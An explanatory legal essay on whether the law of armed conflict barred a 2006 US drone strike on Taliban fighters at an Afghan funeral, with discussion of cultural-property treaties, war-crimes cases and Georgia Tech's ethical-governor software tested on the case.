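# When a lawful target is inside protected cultural property: conflicting rules and what a machine advisor should say

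## What happened at the cemetery in Afghanistan?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the laws of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. It lets a force attack enemy fighters but restricts attacks on cultural property, meaning buildings, sites and objects of great importance to a people's cultural heritage, whether religious or secular. These two parts of the law usually have little to do with each other, but fighters sometimes gather at a shrine or in an old graveyard, which puts a lawful target inside a protected place.

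Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) later recreated one such case, from Afghanistan in 2006, to test software meant to keep armed robots within the law. The software returned both an obligation to fire and a prohibition on firing.

### The image and the decision

In July 2006 a Predator, a remotely piloted US aircraft that can carry missiles, filmed a large group of men standing in several rows near a vehicle on open ground in southern Afghanistan. CBS News, in *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, reported that the military had considered bombing more than 100 insurgents, while NBC News, whose correspondent Kerry Sanders published the picture, put the number at about 190. Either number was large for that war. Motlagh (2006), in *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*, cited NATO officials who claimed that more than 420 Taliban were killed in nine days of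 heavy fighting in Kandahar province that September. A strike on 190 men standing close together might have killed almost half as many at once.

Some of the officers watching wanted to fire but lacked authorization. One of them, whom NBC did not name, recalled that "we were so excited" to have the group in the drone's sights. Sherwell (2006) reported in *Hold fire at Taliban fighters*, published in Britain's Telegraph, that the officers were convinced that prominent Taliban leaders were present.

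The military later said that US forces watched the men for a significant period of time, determined that they were on the grounds of a cemetery, and judged that they were probably holding a funeral for insurgents whom coalition troops had killed nearby earlier that day. Commanders decided not to strike. According to Sherwell, the officers then watched the men split into groups too small for the drone to target and head back towards the mountains.

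None of the news reports mentions civilians in the group. Civilians may still have been there, since a funeral can draw relatives and neighbours, and a grainy aerial image shows little about who people are. According to the reports, though, the cemetery and the funeral prevented the strike, and nobody claimed that the men were the wrong targets.

The public learned of all this in September, when the photograph appeared on Sanders's blog. The military first treated it as a leak. Lieutenant Tamara Lawrence, a spokeswoman in Kabul, said in an Associated Press report archived by Fox News (2015) that someone without the necessary clearance had handed over the picture, and that inquiries had begun. The military later changed its account, saying that the journalist had received the photograph to show that the Taliban were now gathering in larger groups.

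The decision to spare the Taliban funeral drew more anger than the leak did. Sherwell reported amazement in the United States and criticism from relatives of soldiers who had died in Afghanistan. He wrote that it reminded many people of late 2001, when a Predator tracked the Taliban leader Mullah Omar to a building where he was sheltering with 100 fighters, but no order to strike followed. The timing made things worse, because the news reached American readers within days of a Taliban attack on an Afghan funeral. On 10 September, a suicide bomber killed Abdul Hakim Taniwal, the governor of Paktia province, according to the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch. A second bomber then attacked Taniwal's funeral and killed six people, according to *Taliban Extremist Targets Funeral* (2006) from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

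### The rules in play

The operator has one rule to engage groups of enemy fighters and another not to attack cultural property. Both seemed to apply to the decision whether to fire a missile at the cemetery, though the second applies only if a cemetery counts as cultural property, which is not obvious and depends on the treaties.

The law of armed conflict governs how a war is fought, not whether anyone should have started it. *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) describes this law as a carefully crafted balance between states' desire to keep the ability to fight effectively and the need to protect people who take no part in the fighting and spare those who do from unnecessary harm. Many of the law's rules therefore leave room for military need, but others, such as the ban on killing prisoners, do not. Much of the argument about the cemetery is about which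 kind of rule protects cultural property.

Which rules apply also depends on the kind of war this was. Human Rights Watch explains that the conflict of October 2001 was between states, but that it ended when the Taliban government fell and a new one was formed under Hamid Karzai. From then on, Afghan and coalition forces were fighting armed groups inside the country, which the law calls a non-international armed conflict. Some treaty rules apply only to wars between states, so a rule against attacking cultural property can settle this case only if it also covers non-international armed conflicts.

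The principle of distinction requires the parties to tell fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives (objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage). On the usual reading, a member of an armed group may be attacked even when he is not fighting, such as while he sleeps, eats or buries a friend, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The mourners' behaviour therefore did not by itself protect them.

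Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected incidental harm to civilians or protected objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. According to the Associated Press report in Fox News's archive, a Predator fired on a Pakistani tribal area in January of the same year in an attempt to kill Ayman al-Zawahri, the deputy leader of Al Qaeda. The strike missed him and killed at least 13 civilians. The death toll alone does not show whether that attack was disproportionate, because the rule depends on what the planners could expect beforehand. At the cemetery, the planners would have had to weigh damage to the graves, and harm to any civilians nearby, against the value of killing or scattering a force of that size.

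Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when and how its forces may use force. They must stay within the law but can be much stricter, for instance because a commander does not want to turn the local population against his troops. The authority that issued a stricter rule can also withdraw it. A soldier who breaks such a rule disobeys an order but does not necessarily break the law of armed conflict.

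The law of armed conflict permits attacks on fighters but does not require them, so any obligation an operator has to fire comes from his orders. The conflict at the cemetery is therefore between an order to attack and a prohibition whose source has not yet been established.

### Three explanations for one decision

According to CBS News's summary of what sources told NBC, Army officers wanted to attack the ceremony with the Predator's missiles but were prevented by rules of engagement that bar attacks on cemeteries. At least one of the sources had taken part in the mission, which gives his account considerable weight. But he was frustrated by the restriction and complaining about it to a journalist, and none of the news reports quotes the rule. It could have been a flat ban on firing into cemeteries, or a requirement to get approval from higher up that nobody gave.

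The military's statement cited no rule. The news agency AFP quoted it at greatest length, in a dispatch that ran on the same page as Motlagh's article. The military said that coalition forces do not discuss rules of engagement, but "hold themselves to a higher moral and ethical standard than their enemies." It described the group as a "tactically viable enemy target" and said that the decision was not to strike "at that specific location and time". Taken literally, this describes a choice. If the command had believed that the law prohibited the strike, it could easily have said so, and would have had an excellent answer to its critics.

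The third account came later, from Arkin, Wagner and Duncan at Georgia Tech. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, they re-enacted the event under the title "Taliban Muster in Cemetery" and wrote that the laws of war dictate that fighters inside a cultural property should not be attacked. They cited an Associated Press article of 14 September 2006 for the event but, at this point in their paper, no treaty for the law. They then treated the event as "ground truth", the known correct answer used to check a system's output.

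These three accounts differ. NBC's sources attributed the prohibition to the rules of engagement, the military spoke only of moral standards, and Arkin and colleagues attributed the prohibition to the law itself.

Some of these accounts are compatible. A command may ban attacks on cemeteries in its rules of engagement because it holds itself to a higher moral standard, in which case NBC reported the rule and the military gave the reason for it. Rules of engagement also often repeat what the law already requires, so NBC and Georgia Tech could both be right. But Georgia Tech's account, that the law banned the attack, has the least support as an explanation of what happened in July 2006. The commanders' decision to hold their fire does not prove there was a legal ban, because a stricter order or a decision of conscience would explain it equally well.

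There is also some evidence against a general legal ban, or at least evidence that the US military did not believe in one. CBS News noted that Defense Department officials had repeatedly said they tried to be mindful of religious and cultural sensitivities but could not promise always to avoid such sites in battle, because militants often take cover in them. The officials could hardly have said this if they thought the law forbade every attack on fighters at a religious or cultural site. But they may have been wrong about the law, and a cemetery during a burial is different from a mosque from which someone is shooting.

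### The event as a software test

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the field generally credits the Georgia Tech group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, software that checks a machine's actions against explicit ethical rules. Two of its components come up in this case. The ethical governor sits between a robot's control system and its weapons, checks each proposed use of lethal force against coded rules, and blocks any use that a rule forbids. The responsibility advisor shows the user the obligations and prohibitions that apply to a mission and records that he accepts them.

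In the cemetery test, an experimenter played a naive user who logged on and tried to set up the mission. The advisor presented him with an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing on targets near cultural property. Arkin and colleagues counted this as a success because the system had presented all of the mission's obligations and prohibitions, which was what they were testing. They did not test whether a real user would know what to do after reading both.

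A system that controls a weapon must either release it or not, so its designers must settle in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict. An advisory system can show both instructions and leave the conflict to the person reading them. Arkin and colleagues draw a related distinction between an autonomous robot, which can use lethal force without direct human authorization, and a robot that acts as an extension of a human soldier. The Predator of 2006 was the second kind, and the people watching its images disagreed about what to do and made the decision themselves.

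Arkin also used the scenario in a 2009 book, and *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* likens it to the US attack of October 2015 on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz. According to the article, a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital unless a human overrode it. The comparison works for the sites, since software can store the coordinates of a hospital as easily as those of a graveyard, but it works less well for the people there. The law protects patients and medical staff in their own right, whereas everyone who described the men in the cemetery took them for Taliban fighters. A list of forbidden coordinates would have stopped both attacks, but it would not have shown whether the law forbade attacking the cemetery.

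What an operator with both messages should do next depends on where the prohibition comes from. If it comes from the law, he must hold fire, because an order to engage cannot authorize an illegal attack. Arkin and colleagues quote Air Force guidance that members of the armed forces are bound to obey only lawful orders. If it comes from the rules of engagement, he has two instructions from the same chain of command, and he should hold fire and ask whether a superior with the authority to lift the restriction wants to do so. If the commanders in 2006 held back out of moral restraint alone, no rule forbade the strike, and an advisor that reported a prohibition would have misinformed the operator. The Georgia Tech researchers chose the first reading when they wrote that the laws of war dictated the answer. Whether they were right depends on the treaty rules for cultural property.

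## When may cultural property be attacked?

The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on cultural property, but nearly always with exceptions. These exceptions have narrowed since 1907, and some of the strictest conditions bind only states that have joined a 1999 treaty. Arkin and colleagues wrote that the law protected the Afghan cemetery. Whether it did depends on which rules applied to a US drone in July 2006 and whether a village graveyard counts as cultural property.

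### The treaties of 1907, 1954 and 1977

The oldest relevant rule is article 27 of the Hague Regulations, adopted in 1907 as part of a convention on land warfare. During a siege or bombardment, the attacker must take all necessary steps to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, as well as historic monuments and hospitals. Article 27 covers any church or mosque, however plain, but its protection is weak because the attacker only has to do what is possible, and the duty ends if the defender is using the building for any military purpose at the time.

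After the destruction of the Second World War, states wrote a treaty specifically about heritage, the Hague Convention of 1954, which more than 130 states have now joined. An Irish statute, the Oireachtas' *Protection of Cultural Property in the event of Armed Conflict (Hague Convention)* (2017), reprints its text. Article 4(1) forbids the parties to direct any act of hostility against cultural property. It also forbids them to use such property, or its immediate surroundings, in ways likely to expose it to damage, so an army that sets up a firing position in a protected shrine breaks the Convention even if the enemy never fires on it. Article 4(2) lets a party waive these obligations, but "only in cases where military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver".

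The Convention does not define imperative military necessity. The exception for it was already in the draft that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for culture, prepared for the conference, so it was not a late concession to the military. Hladík (1999) reproduces that draft in *The 1954 Hague Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property*.

The Convention covers fewer buildings than article 27 does. It defines cultural property as property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", such as monuments, archaeological sites, works of art and important collections of books. A mosque can qualify, but not merely because people pray in it.

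In 1977 states added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions: Additional Protocol I for wars between states and Additional Protocol II for non-international armed conflicts. Article 52 of Protocol I limits attacks to military objectives and defines everything else as a civilian object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) fact sheet *1954 Convention on the Protection of Cultural Property* (2019) points out that this general rule also protects monuments.

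Article 53 of Protocol I and article 16 of Protocol II prohibit acts of hostility against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that constitute the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples, and neither article contains a waiver. Someone who read only these articles might well conclude that the ban is absolute.

According to *Rule 38. Attacks Against Cultural Property*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, the negotiators left out the waiver because they had in mind a very small class of property, the heritage of all mankind, so important that everyone would recognise it without a sign. The giant Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001, are an example. West Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States said during the negotiations that an attacker could strike even this property if the enemy illegally used it for military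 purposes. States adopted article 53 by consensus, but article 16 by only 35 votes to 15, with 32 abstentions.

### What makes a place a military objective

Article 52 defines a military objective by a two-part test, which the 1999 Second Protocol to the Hague Convention repeats. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that passes only one part of the test is a civilian object.

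*Protection of Cultural Property* (O'Keefe, Péron and colleagues, 2016), a manual for armed forces published by UNESCO and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, describes how a cultural site could pass the first part of the test. A historic fortress might contribute to the fighting by its nature, although once an army has decommissioned it, it is better described as a monument. An old bridge or railway station might contribute by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A building might contribute by its location if it blocks the attacker's line of fire. O'Keefe and colleagues think that in practice an attacker would nearly always have to rely on the site's use, for example when a sniper is in a minaret, an observation post is in a hilltop fort or ammunition is in a museum.

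Using a site does not by itself make it a target, because the use may contribute nothing to the fighting, or destroying the site may gain the attacker nothing. If a dozen fighters sleep in an old caravanserai and leave at dawn, they have used it, perhaps illegally, but an air strike at noon would only destroy an empty building. O'Keefe and colleagues also stress that the test refers to military "action", which means combat and not the wider war effort. Armed guards who protect a monument are not using it in support of military action.

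The men in the Afghan cemetery were burying their dead, which contributes nothing to combat. Arkin and colleagues called the event a muster, and if the men had gathered to launch an operation, their use of the ground would have been closer to military action. But they could have gathered in any field, and all of the coalition's advantage in July 2006 would have come from killing the men, not from damaging the graves. The cemetery was therefore very probably not a military objective, and it would have been illegal to direct an attack at the cemetery itself, whether or not it was cultural property.

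### The conditions added in 1999

Under article 6 of the Second Protocol, a party may rely on imperative military necessity to attack cultural property only when, and for as long as, the property has become a military objective "by its function". There must also be no feasible alternative that offers a similar military advantage.

An attacker who faces enemy troops in a historic building may have several alternatives to attacking it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest going around it, surrounding it and waiting for a surrender, or using snipers against the people inside. If the enemy is bringing supplies over a historic bridge, the attacker may be able to destroy the approach roads instead. Canada and the United Kingdom declared when they joined the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones, so an attacker need not accept an alternative that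 would be impracticable in those circumstances.

Article 6 also requires that an officer who commands at least a battalion (several hundred soldiers) make the decision to attack, unless circumstances leave it to the commander of a smaller force. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that a higher commander has more information and more experience of weighing such things. The attacker must also give an effective advance warning whenever circumstances permit. A warning gives the enemy a chance to leave, or at least to carry away the manuscripts. If the enemy leaves, the site is no longer a military objective and the attacker must spare it.

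Article 6 fits the cemetery badly, as its warning requirement shows. If the enemy is holding a shrine as a strongpoint, a warning that empties the shrine gives the attacker most of what he wants. At the funeral, a warning would have scattered the men and defeated the purpose of the strike. A commander could have argued that circumstances did not permit a warning, but the drafters were evidently thinking of places that an enemy uses for fighting, not of people who happen to be standing in a protected place.

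The Protocol also created a stricter regime, called enhanced protection, for heritage of the greatest importance for humanity. A site gains this protection when an international committee lists it. The state concerned must already protect the site under its own law, and the party that controls the site must declare that it will not use it for military purposes. Article 12 prohibits attacks on listed sites and any use of them in support of military action. Article 13 allows an exception, but each of its conditions is stricter than its counterpart in article 6.

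| | Cultural property in general (article 6) | Under enhanced protection (article 13) |
|---|---|---|
| How the site can become a military objective | By its function | By its use only |
| Alternatives | No feasible alternative offers a similar military advantage | The attack is the only feasible way to end the military use |
| Who decides | The commander of a battalion or larger force, or of a smaller one if circumstances require | The highest operational level of command |
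| Warning | An effective warning where circumstances permit | An effective warning, and reasonable time for the enemy to stop the use |
| When the attacker may skip the procedure | When circumstances do not permit it | Only when immediate self-defence does not permit it |

Articles 6 and 13 treat alternatives to an attack differently. Under article 6 the attacker compares military advantages, so he may reject an alternative that would gain him much less. Article 13 permits an attack only to end the property's military use. If an attacker could end that use by surrounding a listed fortress and waiting, it seems he would have to wait, even if storming it would bring a bigger victory. He must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize damage.

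The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 93 parties to the *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, most recently Kuwait, which joined in March 2026. The list of sites under enhanced protection was very short for a long time. O'Keefe and colleagues counted 12 sites in seven states in December 2016. The list has grown quickly since then, and in November 2024 the committee gave provisional enhanced protection to 34 sites in Lebanon in one emergency session. Sites with enhanced protection can still be damaged. In July, allAfrica (2026) reported extensive damage from the current conflict to the Mount Amel Castles, five fortresses in southern Lebanon that already had this status. The report did not describe how the damage occurred, so it is not evidence that anyone broke article 12.

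Breaking these rules can be a crime by the individual as well as a breach by the state. Under the Irish statute, a person who attacks cultural property in violation of the Protocol can receive up to 30 years in prison. A soldier who acted on an order has a defence if he was legally required to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, or believed it to be lawful. The defence is not available if the order was manifestly unlawful. An operator whose software had just displayed a prohibition on firing would find that defence harder to use.

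### How far military necessity reaches

Governments still disagree about what the waiver in article 4(2) allows. On the broadest view, necessity can justify an attack on a site that is not a military objective, since the waiver does not mention military objectives. The United States came close to this view when it first prepared to join the Convention. The U.S. Senate's *The Hague Convention and the Hague Protocol* (1999), which contains President Clinton's letter requesting the Senate's consent, includes a proposed understanding about the Convention's special protection. Only a handful of places, such as Vatican City, have ever received this older status. The understanding would allow attacks even on these places, by lawful and proportionate means, "if required by military necessity". Clinton also said in his letter that military use was enough to waive the protection, which is the simpler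 test of 1907.

The broad view is now hard to defend for attacks. The ICRC regards it as customary law that a party may attack cultural property only if it is a military objective, and the United States itself accepts that attacks must be directed at military objectives. A party therefore cannot easily invoke an unwritten necessity exception to attack property that falls outside the definition of a military objective.

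Canada and France took a narrower position when they joined the Second Protocol. Both declared that a party may rely on the waiver to attack any cultural property that becomes a military objective. Read literally, this omits the condition that there be no feasible alternative, but Canada also defined "feasible" for that condition, so it evidently accepts it. Canada added that a site can become an objective "by its function" through its nature, location, purpose or use. The drafters chose a different word, "use", for sites under enhanced protection, which suggests that "function" is broader.

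O'Keefe and colleagues take the strictest position. They say that every state, whether or not it is a party to the Protocol, may attack cultural property only as a last resort, when it has no feasible alternative. But they say that states outside the Protocol should follow the rules on the battalion commander and the warning as good practice. If they are right, customary law contains the first half of article 6 but not the second.

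The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015 and updated in July 2023, keeps the wording of the 1954 Convention, permitting acts of hostility against cultural property when military necessity imperatively requires them. It also warns commanders not to confuse necessity with convenience. The warning comes from a memorandum General Eisenhower sent to his forces in Italy in December 1943. He wrote that if they had to choose between destroying a famous building and losing his men, the building had to be destroyed, but that people sometimes said "military necessity" when they meant military or even personal convenience.

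Eisenhower's memorandum contains the best argument for a strike on the cemetery, even if we assume that the cemetery was cultural property and that the strike would have been an act of hostility against it. The roughly 190 men in the picture were likely to kill coalition soldiers later, and no graveyard is worth that many lives. But Eisenhower was describing a direct choice between a building and his soldiers. In July 2006 the men were not attacking anyone, and the officers could follow them with the drone until they left. The men then split into groups too small to target, so waiting did not offer a similar advantage. The officers could not have been certain of this beforehand, though they might have guessed it. A lawyer who accepted the broad view could therefore have approved the strike. On the ICRC's view, the cemetery was not a military objective, so the lawyer would have rejected the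 strike without considering alternatives.

### Dubrovnik and Mostar

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied these rules to an attack on the Old Town of Dubrovnik, a World Heritage site on the Croatian coast. Yugoslav forces under General Pavle Strugar shelled it on 6 December 1991. In 2005, the trial judges found that the shelling had destroyed or damaged 52 buildings and that there were no military objectives in the Old Town or its immediate surroundings. They rejected the argument of military necessity and convicted Strugar because he had failed to prevent the attack or punish those responsible. They sentenced him to eight years in prison, which the appeals judges reduced to seven and a half in 2008.

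The judgment is useful for the cemetery because the trial judges in Strugar's case held that the protection of cultural property depends on its use, not its location. They disagreed with an earlier ICTY judgment, which had suggested that such property could lose its protection if it stood close to military objectives. They added that when a military target is next to a monument, the prosecution may be unable to prove that the attacker was aiming at the monument. A person who hits a protected monument may therefore still be innocent of attacking it.

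The Old Bridge of Mostar, built by the Ottomans in 1566, is a much harder case because it had a military role. In November 1993, during the fighting between Bosnian Croats and the mostly Muslim Bosnian army, a Bosnian Croat tank shelled the bridge until it collapsed. Jadranko Prlić and five other Bosnian Croat leaders later stood trial in The Hague. In 2013 most of the trial judges accepted that the bridge was a military objective, since the Bosnian army was using it to move troops and supplies to the front. They still held that its destruction was a crime, because it isolated the Muslim civilians who depended on the bridge and harmed them out of proportion to the military advantage.

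In 2017 a majority of the appeals judges reversed the findings about the bridge. They reasoned that the bridge was a military objective and destroying it offered a definite military advantage, so its destruction could not be the crime charged, "wanton destruction not justified by military necessity". Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, partly because the majority gave no separate weight to the bridge's status as cultural property. Pocar was also president of the Sanremo institute and wrote a foreword to the manual by O'Keefe and colleagues.

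The appeal judgment is poor evidence of what the law on cultural property requires. The charge concerned the destruction of property in general, so the judges did not have to ask whether the attackers had a feasible alternative to destroying a bridge more than 400 years old, such as cutting the roads that led to it. Article 6 of the Second Protocol would have required them to ask this, but the Protocol did not exist in 1993. For a state outside the Protocol, the judgment gives some support to the view that it is enough for the site to be a military objective. It would not have supported bombing the cemetery, because nobody was moving troops or supplies through it.

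### The rules that applied in July 2006

None of these treaties governed the American strike that never happened.

| Treaty | United States | Afghanistan | Covers non-international armed conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, 1907 | Party | Not a party | No |
| Hague Convention, 1954 | Signed in 1954, joined in 2009 | Joined in 2017 | Yes |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Signed, not ratified | Joined in 2009 | No |
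| Additional Protocol II, 1977 | Signed, not ratified | Joined in 2009 | Yes |
| Second Protocol, 1999 | Not a party | Joined in 2018 | Yes |

The United States was a party only to the Hague Regulations, which, as a treaty, apply to wars between states. By July 2006 the war in Afghanistan was a non-international armed conflict. Presidents Reagan, in 1987, and Clinton, in 1999, had asked the Senate to approve Additional Protocol II, but it had not.

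This left customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as law. The ICRC states the customary rule in two parts, which it regards as applying in every kind of armed conflict. The parties must take special care to avoid damage to buildings dedicated to religion, art, science, education or charity and to historic monuments, unless they are military objectives. They must not attack property of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people unless military necessity imperatively requires it. The first part comes from article 27 and the second from the 1954 Convention. The ICRC cannot make law, and the US government has criticized the methods of its study, but the two largely agree on this point. Clinton's message to the US Senate also treated the protection as customary and subject to military necessity.

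### Is a village cemetery cultural property?

An ordinary village mosque is easier to classify than a cemetery. It is a building dedicated to religion, so it is a civilian object and the attacker must take special care not to damage it. A mosque is cultural property under the 1954 Convention only if it also has great importance to the cultural heritage of a people, as a very old one or one with unusual tilework might.

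A cemetery is also a civilian object, but it is not a building, and the customary rule on religious buildings does not mention burial grounds. A separate customary rule requires the parties to bury the dead respectfully and to respect their graves. That rule governs the treatment of the dead and does not make a graveyard immune from attack.

Some graves are cultural property. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi of war crimes for his part in destroying the mausoleums of Muslim saints in Timbuktu, most of which belonged to a World Heritage site. O'Keefe and colleagues mention ancient burial mounds as an example of places whose value a foreign soldier might miss. Some Afghan graveyards contain a saint's shrine and may be centuries old. But nothing the military or newspapers reported about the cemetery of July 2006 suggests that it was one of these.

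How important property must be to qualify is open to disagreement. The State Department's analysis for the Senate described the definition as "restricted to property of great importance only". O'Keefe and colleagues leave the judgement mainly to the state where the property stands, provided it judges in good faith. They note that the few states that have given figures count their protected buildings and sites in the tens of thousands, far more than a list of masterpieces would contain. Under this approach, Afghanistan could perhaps have claimed protection for many graveyards, but hardly for every village burial ground, since the requirement of great importance would then mean nothing.

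Soldiers who are unsure whether a site is cultural property have to decide without an art historian. O'Keefe and colleagues advise them to treat every object, building and site of historic, artistic or architectural significance on foreign territory as cultural property. This is good advice, because wrongly treating a site as unprotected can destroy something irreplaceable, which is worse than losing some freedom of action. But the advice only applies once there is some sign of significance. On a grainy aerial image, a domed tomb would be such a sign, but rows of recent graves alone would be a weak one.

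A soldier may also be unsure whether the enemy is using a site for fighting. Under Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, the soldier must then presume that a place of worship, house or school is not in military use. For some years, the *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Since its 2023 update, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under either version, the cemetery itself would not have been a lawful target, because nothing suggested that the Taliban were using it to fight.

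The cemetery was therefore most likely a civilian object and not cultural property, so an advisor that labelled it "cultural property" would have been cautious but incorrect. The law prohibited attacking it, as it would have prohibited attacking an empty field or a barn, and any further protection for the people standing in it came from the rules of engagement.

Even if the label was right, the Georgia Tech researchers' rule does not follow from it. Every rule on attacking cultural property, from article 27 to the Second Protocol, protects the property, whereas the researchers wrote that the laws of war protect fighters inside it. The US government did not share their reading either. In 1998 the State Department wrote that military objectives near cultural property were not immune from attack and would not be under the 1954 Convention. The researchers' rule can be right only if firing at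 men in a graveyard counts as attacking the graveyard, or if the expected damage to the graves would have been excessive.

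## Is a strike on fighters in a protected place an attack on the place?

The rules on damage to a protected place depend on what the attacker aims at. If he directs the attack at the place, it must have become a military objective, and he must meet the strict conditions for attacking cultural property. If he directs it at fighters there, the fighters are the object of attack and any harm to the place is incidental damage. He must take precautions to limit that damage and must not attack if he expects it to be excessive. O'Keefe and colleagues treat these as two distinct questions and tell planners to ask both.

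The legality of a strike at the Afghan cemetery depends on the answer. The cemetery was not a military objective, so no gain could have justified directing an attack at it, but a strike directed at the men could have been lawful if the expected harm to the graves and to any civilians was not excessive.

### Aiming at the men or at the place

Fighters often enter civilian buildings for reasons unrelated to the war. *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021), published in Articles of War by the US Military Academy at West Point, says that their presence does not turn a shop or an ordinary government office into a military objective. An attacker may still strike them there, but any damage to the building is collateral damage, which the attacker must limit and weigh against the military advantage of the strike. The men at the funeral fit this description well. Open ground is also an easier case than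 a building because there is less to destroy.

The manual by O'Keefe and colleagues supports the same reading in several places. They list troop concentrations among the lawful targets whose bombardment can damage heritage incidentally. They also suggest using snipers against fighters inside a historic building as an alternative to attacking the building, which makes sense only if shooting the fighters is not an attack on the building. Their account of a 2011 strike in Libya is stronger evidence. Coalition aircraft destroyed a radar installation that government forces had placed on top of a Roman fortification near Leptis Magna, and left the fortification unharmed. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the strike as an example of avoiding incidental damage, even though the radar was on the monument itself.

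The 1954 Convention forbids "any act of hostility directed against such property", and the word "directed" refers to the attacker's aim. The Statute of the International Criminal Court has similar wording, and the ICRC points out that the crime consists of intentionally directing attacks against religious buildings or historic monuments that are not military objectives. On the opposing reading of the Convention, anyone who fires a missile into a shrine commits a hostile act against the shrine, whoever he hopes to kill. Every strike that hit a monument would then count as directed against it, and there would be little need for a separate rule on incidental damage.

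A better argument concerns attacks that work by destroying the place. Suppose fighters are behind the thick walls of a shrine, and the attacker kills them by bombing the roof so that it collapses on them. He can hardly call the collapse an unwanted side effect. According to Articles of War, planners who must bring down a whole building to reach what is inside think of the building as the target. If the law does the same, and the fighters are only sheltering in the shrine, the strike is an illegal attack on a civilian object. One could reply that the attacker wants only to kill the fighters, so the loss of the shrine is still incidental damage that he should weigh. It is safer to treat such a strike as an attack on the shrine, because the commander must then show that the shrine is a military objective and that he has no feasible alternative.

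This difficulty does not arise in the cemetery case. Breaking headstones would not have helped to kill anyone, and if the men had walked into the next field, the crew would have aimed at them there.

### How much of a building becomes a target

A building can become a military objective once fighters shoot from it, store weapons in it or command troops from it. Lawyers disagree about how much of the building then becomes one.

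The argument in Articles of War grew out of Israel's destruction of the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza in May 2021. The 12-storey building contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and Israel said Hamas was using several floors. The Israeli military gave an hour's warning and then brought down the whole tower, saying this was the only way to destroy those floors. Israel, Denmark and the United States regard such a building as a single military objective. On this view, the proportionality assessment need not include damage to parts the enemy is not using, although Israel and Denmark often consider it as a matter of policy.

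The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective but wants attackers to weigh the harm to its civilian parts. It cites the trial judgment on the Old Bridge of Mostar in support. Articles of War rejects the comparison, because the whole bridge served the Bosnian army and the judges were counting the hunger and illness its loss would cause. The article proposes that if an attacker can identify the floor or room the enemy is using and hit only that, the rest of the building should keep its civilian status. The author knew of no state that had adopted this view.

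For a shrine with a sniper in one minaret, the dispute matters less than it would for an office block. On the American view, damage to the rest of the same structure would not count in the proportionality assessment. But if the shrine is cultural property, the attacker still needs imperative military necessity, and he can rarely claim that stopping one sniper required destroying the shrine. All sides assess clearly separate buildings individually, even if a covered walkway joins them, so a library across the courtyard would remain a civilian object. Once the sniper has left for good, the minaret becomes a civilian object again.

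### Who at the funeral was a lawful target?

In a war between states, uniforms identify most of the lawful human targets. The Taliban were an armed group without uniforms, so a planner had to distinguish its members from civilians who sympathized with it, fed it or were related to its members. Members are lawful targets at any time, including at a burial, but civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

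The ICRC and the United States define membership in an armed group differently. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC counts a person as a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to prepare, command or carry out combat. Someone who only cooks or raises money for the group remains a civilian. The US *Law of War Manual* allows attacks on anyone who belongs to the group, whatever their role, just as an enemy may attack an army cook as well as a rifleman.

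Both sides have serious arguments. The boundaries of armed groups are unclear, and many villagers do chores for them out of loyalty, fear or need, so a broad test would expose to attack many people who never touch a weapon. But the ICRC's test gives an insurgent group's cook more protection than a regular army's cook, which oddly seems to reward fighting without a uniform.

The difference could have changed the number of lawful targets at the cemetery. If 40 of the 190 men were cooks, tailors and fundraisers, an American planner would still have counted 190 lawful targets, while a planner who followed the ICRC would have counted 150 and would have had to weigh the other 40 deaths as civilian harm. The second planner might still have approved the strike, since 150 fighters in one place is a very large target. But he could not have made the count from the air, because a cook standing in a row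 of mourners looks the same as a fighter.

Fathers, brothers and neighbours of the dead would have been civilians on both tests, because attending a fighter's burial is not taking part in hostilities. Under the rule explained in Just Security, an online law journal, their presence would not have made the fighters immune, but the attacker would have had to weigh the harm he expected to do to them. American rules now resolve any doubt about an individual in his favour, under the presumption of protection announced in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

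Some of the mourners may also have been wounded, since the coalition had fought insurgents nearby earlier that day. Wounds protect a fighter from attack only if they leave him unable to fight and he does not try to, so a man with a bandaged arm who can still use a rifle remains a lawful target. Fighters who clearly show that they want to surrender are protected too, but standing unarmed with a bowed head is not a surrender. A mullah who only ministered to the fighters would have been protected as religious personnel. Just Security notes that the Defense Department does not count harm to protected military personnel, such as medics and chaplains, in the proportionality assessment. An American planner might therefore have left the mullah out of that assessment.

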